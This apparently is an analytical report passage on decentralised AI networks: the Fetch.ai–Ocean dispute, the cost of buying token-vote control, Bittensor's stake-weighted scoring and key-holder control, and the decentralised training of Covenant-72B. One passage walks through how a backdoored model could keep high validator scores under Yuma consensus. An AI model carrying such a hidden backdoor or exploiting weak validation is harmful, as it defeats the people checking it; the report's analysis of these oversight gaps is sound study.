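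The Alliance asked Ocean which votes had authorised the conversion and the sales, and who had elected the keyholders. These questions were reasonable, but similar ones apply to the Alliance. Its board announced in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* that it would suspend the bridge for converting OCEAN into FET, and mentioned no vote on the suspension. The founders had promised in 2024 that conversion would stay open indefinitely. About 270 million OCEAN, spread over 37,334 addresses, had not yet been converted.

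That left 110 million FET that the Alliance had created for OCEAN holders who might convert later. The board sought legal advice on whether it could let the community decide what to do with them. Polkachu's *Burn Remaining 110 Million FET Tokens* gives the text of Proposal 37, which put destroying them to a vote of Fetch stakers. OCEAN holders had the most to lose from this, but holding OCEAN gives no vote on the Fetch chain.

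### The case in New York

On 24 October 2025 the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. Any deal had collapsed by 4 November, when a Fetch.ai company and three token holders filed a class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (*Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, case 1:25-cv-9210).

CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* reports that the plaintiffs say Ocean described oceanDAO as autonomous while a small group controlled it and sold about 263 million FET, over 10% of the tokens then in circulation. In their complaint, they allege fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract, among other things, and seek damages and the return of the proceeds. Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, called the lawsuit strange and said it seemed "designed for consumption on social media". Goertzel said Ocean's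 conduct had unpleasantly surprised him, but he left the legal questions to the lawyers.

According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026, arguing that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over the decentralised organisation. Law360's coverage ends there, and Blockworks lists the case as pending, so the allegations against Ocean remain unproven. If the jurisdiction argument succeeded, people harmed by an AI system that a DAO controlled might have trouble finding anyone to sue.

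### Control through keys

In September 2026 a thief gained control of part of the Alliance's infrastructure without a token vote, by obtaining signing keys that authorise the bridges that move tokens between blockchains. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reports that the thief drained 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge and sold them for about $1.2 million. The keys also allowed the thief to create 900 million counterfeit AGIX and large amounts of other tokens. The thief's total profit was around $2.25 million. Bitquery, the firm that investigated, warned that most of the signing keys had still not been changed.

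If such a network ran an AGI, the AGI's safety would likewise depend on who controlled the software and the machines, however well the votes were organised.

### What a majority would cost

Buyers can also acquire votes openly. The Alliance's token had a market value of about $315 million in July 2026, so half of all tokens would have cost just under $160 million at that price. Ben Cottier and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest AI training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that can afford such a run could buy half the Alliance's tokens for about a sixth of the money, if the token price did not change.

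The price would rise, because a buyer on that scale would quickly exhaust the cheap offers. If it rose steadily and tripled by the end, the buyer would pay double the starting price on average, or about $315 million in total. Some holders might refuse to sell.

But the buyer doesn't need half of all tokens, since only staked tokens count in a vote and many of those aren't used. Suppose other holders still stake 552 million FET, as in April 2024, and vote with 248 million of them. To pass a proposal against *V* tokens cast as NoWithVeto, a buyer needs more than 2*V*, which keeps the vetoes below a third. To block a proposal with *Y* tokens cast in favour, the buyer needs only *Y*/2. The table uses a price of about 11.6 cents, which is the July market value divided by the total supply of 2.72 billion given in the Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* on Paal.

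| The buyer's aim | FET needed | Cost at 11.6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Own half of all tokens | 1,360 million | $158 million |
| Block a proposal with 248 million Yes votes | 124 million | $14 million |
| Pass a proposal against 248 million No votes | 248 million | $29 million |
| Pass a proposal when nobody else votes | 368 million | $43 million |
| Pass a proposal against 248 million NoWithVeto votes | 496 million | $57 million |
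| Pass a proposal when all 552 million other staked tokens vote NoWithVeto | 1,104 million | $128 million |

These figures are rough. The stolen FET sold for about 14 cents each in September, which would raise every cost by about a fifth, and the amount staked has probably changed since 2024. A buyer may do better when some opponents vote No than when nobody else votes, because the No votes count towards the 40% quorum. Blocking a proposal is the cheapest option, so an emergency safety measure that needed a vote would be easier to stop than to pass.

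Ocean Expeditions, an entity with a single director, received 286 million FET in July 2025, more than the 247 million with which holders had approved the merger. If it had staked those tokens, it could have outvoted a turnout of 247 million on its own.

Defenders of token voting can reply that nobody has much reason to spend $29 million on the settings of a small blockchain, and that the token would cost far more if the network ran something as valuable as an AGI. The price probably would rise, but it would reflect what traders expect to gain from holding FET, which carries no published right to the network's revenue. A government that wanted control of an AGI for military reasons might be willing to pay far more than any trader.

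### Evidence from other token votes

Low turnout and lopsided results like the Alliance's are common among DAOs, as is concentrated voting power. In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer found that a small number of addresses held most of the voting power in each of three large DAOs, Compound, Uniswap and ENS. They also found that these large voters rarely overturned what the rest of the community wanted. This is somewhat reassuring, though it may only mean that the votes were rarely important enough to contest.

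A 2026 vote at World Liberty Financial, a crypto firm linked to Donald Trump, decided when early investors could sell their tokens. The four largest Yes voters cast almost 40% of all votes, according to Protos' *WLFI token falls 18% as governance vote branded a 'scam'*. The firm had told holders that it would indefinitely lock the tokens of anyone who voted against. It had also frozen the tokens of the crypto billionaire Justin Sun, one of its best-known critics, so he could not vote.

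Voters can also borrow the tokens they vote with. A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans of about $1 billion to gain a large majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, and passed a proposal to hand over its funds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

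This trick would not work on the Fetch chain, where a vote takes five days, but an ordinary loan might. Cosmos chains by default make stakers wait 21 days to get their tokens back, so a borrower would need the tokens for about 26 days, including the vote. At 20% annual interest, borrowing $29 million worth of FET for that long would cost around $400,000. The borrower would not have to buy any votes, but would have to find lenders with that many tokens and put up security for the loan.

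### Proposed remedies

Even crypto investors concede that the first generation of DAOs went badly, though some want to try again. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, as saying that the industry had spent ten years rediscovering that direct democracy is a bad idea.

One common way to help with ignorance and low turnout is to let holders appoint delegates who study the proposals and vote on their behalf. This also concentrates votes among fewer voters, as the Fetch chain's validators already do.

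Other remedies make votes harder to buy. A DAO can count only tokens held before a proposal appeared, which prevents people from voting with tokens borrowed through flash loans. It can also give more weight to tokens locked up for years, or delay a decision after the vote so that opponents have time to respond or sell. Goertzel would like reputation to count as well as tokens.

Quadratic voting goes further by making each additional vote cost more tokens than the last. A holder gets votes equal to the square root of the tokens they commit, so 10,000 tokens buy 100 votes instead of 10,000. But on a permissionless network the holder can spread the tokens over 10,000 wallets and get 10,000 votes, so quadratic voting works only with identity checks.

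A security council could veto a hostile takeover within hours, whereas even an uncontested proposal on the Fetch chain takes five days. A council would also concentrate power, so token holders would need some way to remove its members.

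## Bittensor: paying for machine intelligence by stake-weighted scores

Bittensor uses staked tokens to judge the quality of AI work, which the Alliance never put to a vote. Its blockchain pays contributors in newly issued tokens, based on scores weighted by the stake behind them. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer known online as Const, founded the network in 2019 with the computer scientist Ala Shaabana.

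### Subnets, miners and validators

The network consists of subnets, separate competitions that each pay for one kind of work, such as generating text, predicting how proteins fold or training a model. In March 2026 there were 128 subnets, each with room for 256 participants (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Each subnet's owner sets the task and the method of testing. *Miners*, a name borrowed from Bitcoin, do the work, and *validators* test and score the miners. On a text subnet, for example, a validator might send many miners the same question and score their answers by the owner's method.

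Most of the money comes from new tokens, so miners can earn a living before the subnet has any paying customers. Bittensor's main token, TAO, is capped at 21 million. Since December 2025 the network has issued half a TAO every 12 seconds, worth about $1.2 million a day at the March price. For years 41% of each subnet's share went to its miners, 41% to its validators and the people who had staked tokens with them, and 18% to its owner. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to change the split once a week, but they must leave at least a third for the miners and can take no more than a third themselves.

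Fortune (2025) described Bittensor as promising a decentralised alternative to Big Tech. The project's disclosure filing, Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, argues that a handful of corporations build the leading models, that these models inherit the corporations' values, biases and interests, and that Bittensor can be to them what Bitcoin is to government money. Steeves, writing as Const, says in *Bittensor Paradigm* that many people want an alternative to the "top-down world" that the technology giants are creating.

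This is an argument about concentration of power. The values that the network's models would inherit instead depend on who writes the subnets' rules and who holds the stake.

### How the market divides the money

Until February 2025 the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Bittensor then gave every subnet its own token, called alpha, and left the decision to investors. A smart contract holds a pool of TAO and alpha for each subnet, and the price of one alpha is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha. Investors put in TAO and take out alpha, which raises the price. The network first divided new TAO among subnets in proportion to these prices. In November 2025 it began using the net flow of investment into each subnet instead, and in July 2026 it went back to prices, averaged over time.

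These prices are an imperfect guide to the quality of the work. Maymin shows that adding *d* TAO to a pool that holds *T* raises the price by about 2*d*/*T*. Ten TAO raise the price by 2% in a pool of 1,000 TAO and by 0.02% in a pool of 100,000. Over 13 months, the tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by about 1% a day before trading costs. The gap roughly halved after the network halved its issue of new TAO, as the formula predicts. Most of the gap probably had little to do with the quality of the subnets' AI.

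Some teams also bought their own tokens to attract more of the new TAO. *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, reports that a spring 2026 update was meant to close that loophole.

### The scoring rule

Within a subnet, a program called Yuma consensus turns the validators' scores into pay. It first finds a *consensus score* for each miner. Bittensor's *kappa* defines this as the highest score that validators with at least half of the active stake support, where a validator supports a score by giving the miner that much or more. The program cuts any higher score to the consensus score and leaves lower ones alone. It then weights each score by the validator's stake and adds up the results:

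*R* = Σ stake × min(score, consensus score)

Suppose three validators hold 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of the stake, and they score miner A at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the first validator supports 0.9, and its 0.40 of the stake is not enough. The first two support 0.3, and together they hold 0.75. The consensus score is therefore 0.3, and the first validator's 0.9 counts as 0.3.

| Validator | Stake | Score for A | Score that counts | Stake × score |
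|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.275 |

Without the cut, A's total would have been 0.515. Each miner is paid according to its share of all the miners' totals. If the only other miner, B, gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, its consensus score is 0.7 and its total is 0.46. A then receives 0.275 out of 0.735, or about 37% of the miners' pay. If the first validator was trying to enrich a friend, the rule has largely prevented it.

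If the first validator instead holds 0.55 of the stake, and the other two hold 0.30 and 0.15, its scores become the consensus scores because it holds more than half. A's consensus score rises to 0.9 and B's falls to 0.1. The other validators' lower scores for A reduce its total to 0.615, but their high scores for B now count as only 0.1 each. A's share of the pay rises to 86%, although the other two validators both think B is much better. If the first validator gave A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, A would receive all the pay.

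Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority. Each validator builds up a *bond* with a miner, which is roughly its share of the miner's total stake-weighted scores, averaged over time. Whenever that miner does well, the validator collects a matching share of the validators' pay. A validator that scores a successful miner too low builds up a smaller bond, and the program can discount the part of a score above the consensus when it calculates the bond. A validator therefore earns the most by predicting how the majority of stake will score each miner.

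This tempts validators to copy one another's scores instead of testing anything. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that Bittensor can keep scores encrypted until a set time, which makes copying harder. Encryption does not help if all the validators honestly run the same poor test.

### Agreement without truth or safety

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* promises protection against collusion only while honest validators hold most of the stake. Its developers tested this in simulations with 512 participants, in which a dishonest group gave its own miners high scores for no work. With 60% of the stake, the honest group could keep its position if its miners did at least 60% of the useful work and its validators agreed perfectly about quality. The requirement rose to 67% when their scores varied moderately, and to 73% when they varied more. The rule is therefore weakest where quality is hard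 to judge, because cheating is harder to distinguish from honest disagreement.

These simulations assume that honest validators know the correct scores, but finding those scores is the hard part of judging safety. Miner A could, for example, offer a model with a backdoor that no ordinary question reveals. If all three validators in the first example test the model and honestly score it 0.9, A's total is 0.9. If the third validator, with 0.25 of the stake, then discovers the backdoor and lowers its score to zero, the consensus score stays at 0.9 because the other two still support it, and A's total falls only to 0.675. The validator that found the backdoor also gradually loses its income from A.

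If the second validator also accepted the discovery, support for 0.9 would fall to 0.40 of the stake and A would earn nothing. So the rule can penalise a dangerous model once the holders of most of the stake recognise the danger and choose to act on it. But their agreement on a score doesn't guarantee that the score is true or that a high-scoring model is safe. An owner could also set up a subnet that pays miners to find backdoors, and the same rule would reward that work.

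### Who holds the stake

The protection against collusion would be strong if stake were widely spread. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together have controlled a majority.

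Some of this concentration follows from the design. Miners can work without much stake, while validators collect stake from other holders, so a count that mixes the two will always look unequal. But among validators alone, the top 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The wallet counts probably also exaggerate the concentration, because some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets over the period, far more than could have taken part at once. But when Lui and Sun compared wallets day by day, it still took only about 1–2% of them to reach a majority of the stake. In a full subnet of 256 participants, that would be three to five wallets. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people may be even smaller.

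Rewards were less concentrated than stake, but the richest 1% of wallets still received about 24% of them in the median subnet. A miner's pay correlated much more strongly with its stake (mostly 0.5 to 0.8) than with its performance (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards money more than quality.

The performance measure is too weak to support that conclusion fully. Bittensor calls this measure trust, and it is the proportion of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after the program cuts the high scores. A bad miner whom every validator scores at 0.1 has perfect trust, because nothing needs cutting, and it rightly earns little. A weak link between trust and pay is therefore partly to be expected. The figures on concentration don't have this problem. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may have some interest in finding fault with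 Bittensor, but others can check their data, which come from a public blockchain.

They suggest counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile. In their data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A rich holder could get around the cap by splitting the stake among many wallets, as with quadratic voting, although a limit of 256 participants and the cost of joining would make this harder.

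Their data end the day before Bittensor introduced the subnet tokens, so the distribution may have changed considerably since. Bittensor lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, in which the validator with the highest stake determines the miners' pay. In a subnet that chose it, that validator would have the same power as the 0.55 holder in the example, perhaps with much less than half of the stake.

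### Who can change the chain

Only the chain's administrators can change the half-of-stake threshold, and stakers have no vote on it. According to *Governance*, Bittensor's official page on the subject, three keys of the Opentensor Foundation control every upgrade and every other privileged operation. The holders of these keys form the "Triumvirate", and any two of them can act together. They can also pause the chain. Blockworks reports that they are employees of the foundation, which has not disclosed their names.

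Permissionless entry also applies only to the subnets. According to Bittensor's documentation, its blockchain uses *proof of authority*, in which only approved computers can add blocks or make them final. Other people can run computers that check the record. A second organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the approved computers and develops the core software. Steeves works there as a developer.

Stakeholders used to have a formal check on the Triumvirate. According to a December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* page, a majority of the Senate, made up of the validators with the most stake behind them, had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software.

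Two stolen or coerced keys would be enough to replace Bittensor's rules, whereas an attacker on Ethereum would have to put a huge stake at risk. The advantage is that somebody can intervene quickly if a subnet does serious harm. But Bittensor does not yet deliver the freedom from central control that it promises, which became the subject of a public quarrel in April 2026.

### Covenant AI's exit

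Covenant AI, founded by Sam Dare, ran three subnets, Templar, Basilica and Grail, which had produced a large language model, Covenant-72B. The model's announcement in March helped set off a 90% rally in TAO. On 9 April Dare announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes his accusation that Steeves kept "effective control over the triumvirate" and made changes whenever he liked, without process or consensus.

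Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending the flow of new tokens to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to apply pressure.

Steeves denied all this the next day. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, he said he had no special power to suspend payments, and that he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all of the rewards meant for miners. He put the sales at less than 1% of his investment in those subnets, though another subnet's owner, defending him, put the figure at about 5%. He said his only act of moderation was to temporarily stop Dare from deleting other people's criticism.

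Both accounts of the payments could be partly true. At the time, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on the net flow of investment into its token, so a large sale by anyone would reduce that share. Steeves accepts that his sales had this effect. A founder with large holdings can therefore cut a subnet's income without a privileged key. The blockchain cannot show whether he meant to punish the subnet or had lost confidence in it.

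TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports a low of about $253, a fall of roughly 25%. Templar's token lost almost 63% in a day.

Dare seems to have sold before most of the other investors could. TAO Daily reports that blockchain records show two transfers from his wallets, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement. The TAO came from sales of subnet tokens and was worth about $10 million. On 10 April, The Defiant had described the same allegation as unverified and noted that Dare had not responded. If the records are right, he profited from an exit that cost his supporters a lot of money. That is a good reason to distrust his account of the quarrel, but it doesn't affect who holds the upgrade keys.

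Steeves later admitted that Bittensor is not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he decides its direction with a small group of trusted engineers. He wrote this in a June essay, which TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, and that decentralising too early would lock in a mediocre design. He also pointed out that anyone can mine or start a subnet without identification, and that the founders set aside no tokens for themselves before the launch.

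### Contestable subnets

The first reform after the dispute dealt with subnet owners who leave. Covenant AI still held the owner keys to its three subnets and could keep collecting 18% of their new tokens. Steeves proposed letting other holders take over a subnet by locking up its tokens, which earns them a score called *conviction* that grows over time.

The rule took effect in July 2026, and the developers tightened it in August. A single participant can now become the owner of a subnet over a year old once their conviction exceeds 18% of the subnet's eligible tokens and is higher than anyone else's. At the rate Arbos gives, conviction reaches about 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Someone who locked 20% of the tokens would need about 99 days to reach 18%, if the supply did not change. Tokens locked in support of the current owner count immediately.

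The average subnet's tokens were worth about $11 million in March 2026, so 20% would have cost a little over $2 million, before the purchase drove up the price. On a community call in April, holders asked what would stop a rich attacker from seizing a subnet to wreck it. In TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*, Steeves replies that the attacker's tokens would be locked while everyone else could sell, leaving the attacker with a worthless investment. Validators could also refuse to follow the new owner's rules. These risks should deter someone who wants a profit, but would not deter a competitor or government willing to spend $2 million to shut a project down.

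The reform also gives large holders, including Steeves, a formal route to ownership. He said on the call that he was one of the biggest holders of Templar's token and would lock all of it, then hand the subnet to a team of miners. The reform did not address Dare's main complaint, since the Triumvirate's keyholders installed the new rule without a vote by stakers.

### The plan to give up the keys

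In May 2026 Steeves promised on-chain governance by the summer. It was still not running in early August, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, and it does not appear in the project's list of releases up to October. Under the plan, a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to a panel of at most 32 voters, made up of 16 large stakeholders and the owners of 16 highly priced subnets. The panel would have between one and two days to vote, and the change would go ahead unless at least 51% voted against it.

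This would give outsiders a real veto for the first time since the Senate disappeared. But a full panel would have to cast 17 votes against a proposal quickly to veto it, and ordinary holders would have no vote. The Triumvirate could still block any proposal at the first stage.

Steeves's June essay goes much further. He compares Bittensor with Bitcoin, whose creator gave up control after about two and a half years, and expects to give up control of Bittensor within eighteen months, by about December 2027. The keys would then be thrown away, and nobody could change the network's rules.

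The Triumvirate can now stop the chain from paying for something dangerous, though it cannot switch off models on the miners' own machines. It is unclear what would happen to that power. Steeves's May plan would have let the new governance system cut off payments to subnets that abuse the network, which is hard to reconcile with a chain that nobody can alter. If the panel survives, a few dozen wealthy participants will share the power to stop payments with the Triumvirate. If no governing body survives, stopping payments to a harmful subnet will depend on its investors and validators, who earn money from keeping it running.

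## Covenant-72B: a large model trained by anonymous, paid contributors

Bittensor can offer an alternative to the technology giants only if strangers can train a powerful AI model without a giant's data centre. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, was the largest test of this up to then. It is a language model with 72.7 billion parameters (weights). Anyone with enough hardware could help train it anonymously, and the network paid contributors in tokens according to how much their work improved the model.

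### Why training normally needs one data centre

A developer trains a language model by making it predict the next piece of a text, called a *token*, and adjusting its weights to reduce the prediction error, called the *loss*. These tokens are unrelated to crypto tokens.

Thousands of chips share the work, each calculating how its portion of the text should change the weights. The chips combine their results before they move on, because otherwise each would soon be training a different model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this several times a second. Data centres have special high-speed links for this traffic, but household internet connections are far too slow. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives an example based on DeepSeek-V3,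 a model with 671 billion parameters. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the some 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

### Training alone and sending less

One remedy is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends only the overall change in its weights. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start the next round from there. Epoch AI reports that participants can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

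The copies diverge while they train separately, and this does more harm as participants join. Going from one participant to eight harms the model about as much as cutting the training computation by a third. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo's messages are still about as large as the model. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, makes them much smaller. Each participant divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to one of four levels. It stores everything it doesn't send, shrinks the stored values by 5%, and adds them to the next round's changes. Suppose a weight changes by 0.01 every round, and only values above 0.03 are sent. The stored value grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and 0.0371, so the participant sends it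 in the fourth round. Small changes in a consistent direction therefore add up until they are sent, while random ones mostly cancel out.

Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position in the block. The 64 values sent from each block therefore take 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. For Covenant-72B, this reduces each message from about 290 gigabytes to about 2.

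*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of each update participants can hold back without harming the model, using 512-million-parameter models and eight participants. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when participants sent about 3% of the values, with roughly 900 times less traffic than ordinary training over the whole run. The local store seems to help by keeping the model moving in the direction of its recent updates. But when participants sent under 1%, the loss rose to 2.79. Participants in the Covenant run sent 1.6%, which is between these two levels.

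### How the Gauntlet scores and pays strangers

A company can trust the machines in its own data centre. A network that pays anonymous people will attract some who would rather collect the tokens without doing the training. Covenant AI's answer is a scoring system called the Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe in detail. Sam Dare and Jacob Steeves, who fell out so publicly a year later, are both among the co-authors. Each round works as follows:

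1. Every participant trains on text that the system has assigned to it, and uploads its update to online storage before a deadline.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many of the updates. It looks at whether each one arrived on time and has the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model still matches the validator's own.
3. The validator picks a few participants at random for a full test. It measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies the participant's update to its own copy and measures again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the update scores 0.003. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.
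4. The validator repeats the measurement on the text it had assigned to that participant. Somebody who really trained on this text should have improved the model more there than elsewhere. Somebody who copied another participant's update shows no such advantage, and their *effort factor*, a running average of these comparisons, drifts towards zero. Failing a quick check also cuts this factor by a quarter.
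5. Scores jump around from round to round, so the validator uses only the order in which the tested participants finished. It updates a long-term rating for each, much as an online game rates its players.
6. The validator multiplies the rating by the effort factor and posts the result to the blockchain, which pays the participants.

Pay is proportional to the square of the gap between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the group. Someone 4 points above the lowest score earns four times as much as someone 2 points above it. This discourages people from splitting their hardware among many false identities, because one strong participant earns more than several weak ones. It also favours whoever can afford the most hardware.

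The system then takes the updates of the highest scorers, 15 in the early run and up to 20 for Covenant-72B. It rescales them so that nobody can wreck the model with one enormous update, then combines them into the shared model with roughly equal weight.

Bittensor's Yuma consensus can combine several validators' scores to set contributors' pay. But in the 2025 version, the validator with the most stake alone decided whose updates entered the model, and also supplied the model's official copy. Lidin and colleagues (2025) chose this for simplicity and write that later versions could spread the task across validators. Until then, one large stakeholder has a great deal of power over what the model learns.

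### A trial with 1.2 billion parameters

The Gauntlet's first large test was to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Covenant AI's researchers, then working under the name Templar, also trained a comparison model by the standard method with 15 machines. The two models did about equally well, and both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the network's model scored 71.4% and the comparison model 71.9%. On easy school science questions, they scored 59.2% and 58.9% respectively.

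The comparison model used 120 billion tokens of text. The network's model used between 100 and 200 billion, and the exact figure is unknown because participants could process more text than the default. Its loss fell faster in the first half of the run, probably because some participants processed this extra text. The trial therefore shows that payment can get useful work out of strangers, but not that they are as efficient as a data centre.

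### The 72-billion-parameter run

The main run began in September 2025, after practice runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, almost all from public web text. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The rest failed a check, scored too low or exceeded the limit of 20 updates per round.

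At least 70 registered participants contributed over the whole run. The authors call this a lower bound because a registration on Bittensor can change hands. But one person can also hold several registrations, so the number of people might be smaller. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, so few of the anonymous contributors can have been hobbyists with a gaming computer.

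Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model, was 82.1%, though that model was a seventh of the size. At about 21 minutes per round, Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds would take about three months.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's stated connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. In a full round, each participant has to download 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes each. At 500 megabits per second this takes about ten minutes, and the share of time spent computing would drop below 70%. At 500 *megabytes* per second it takes 76 seconds. The units may be a mistake, but in that case the run needed connections eight times as fast as the paper states, which few homes have.

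A common estimate of the computation in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ *FLOP* (single arithmetic operations). The table applies the same formula to the models that Lidin and colleagues used as baselines. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

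| Model | Training set-up | Parameters | Text tokens | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
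| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier internet-trained models. One of those, Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, scored no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers. Compared with LLaMA-2-70B and K2, which were trained in data centres, Covenant-72B scores higher on MMLU but lower on HellaSwag. The MMLU lead comes from the last 1.3% of its training, when Covenant AI switched from ordinary web text to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Just before the switch it scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both models.

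Still, the network got about as much out of its computation as Meta did with LLaMA-2-70B, which is impressive for a group of strangers connected by the internet. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

### The distance to the frontier

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 300 times as much as Covenant-72B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and companies rarely publish such figures, so the gap between Covenant-72B and the leading models of late 2026 is probably larger. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

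Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Covenant-72B was below that trend. It used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report had appeared 15 months earlier. Over 15 months, growth of 20 times a year would have produced a 42-fold increase, and growth of 5 times a year a 7.5-fold one. On this comparison, decentralised training kept pace with the frontier but did not narrow the gap. The comparison uses only two runs, however, and a single large project could change the result.

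Epoch AI expects assembling enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections, because developers have several ways of saving bandwidth that they have not yet combined. It looked at two earlier networks to see how many machines people might contribute. One was Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it had enough capacity for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or about 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues warn that such figures do not carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of workload.

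Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth around $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 6,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. But the largest training runs would also reach that level by late 2026 if they kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

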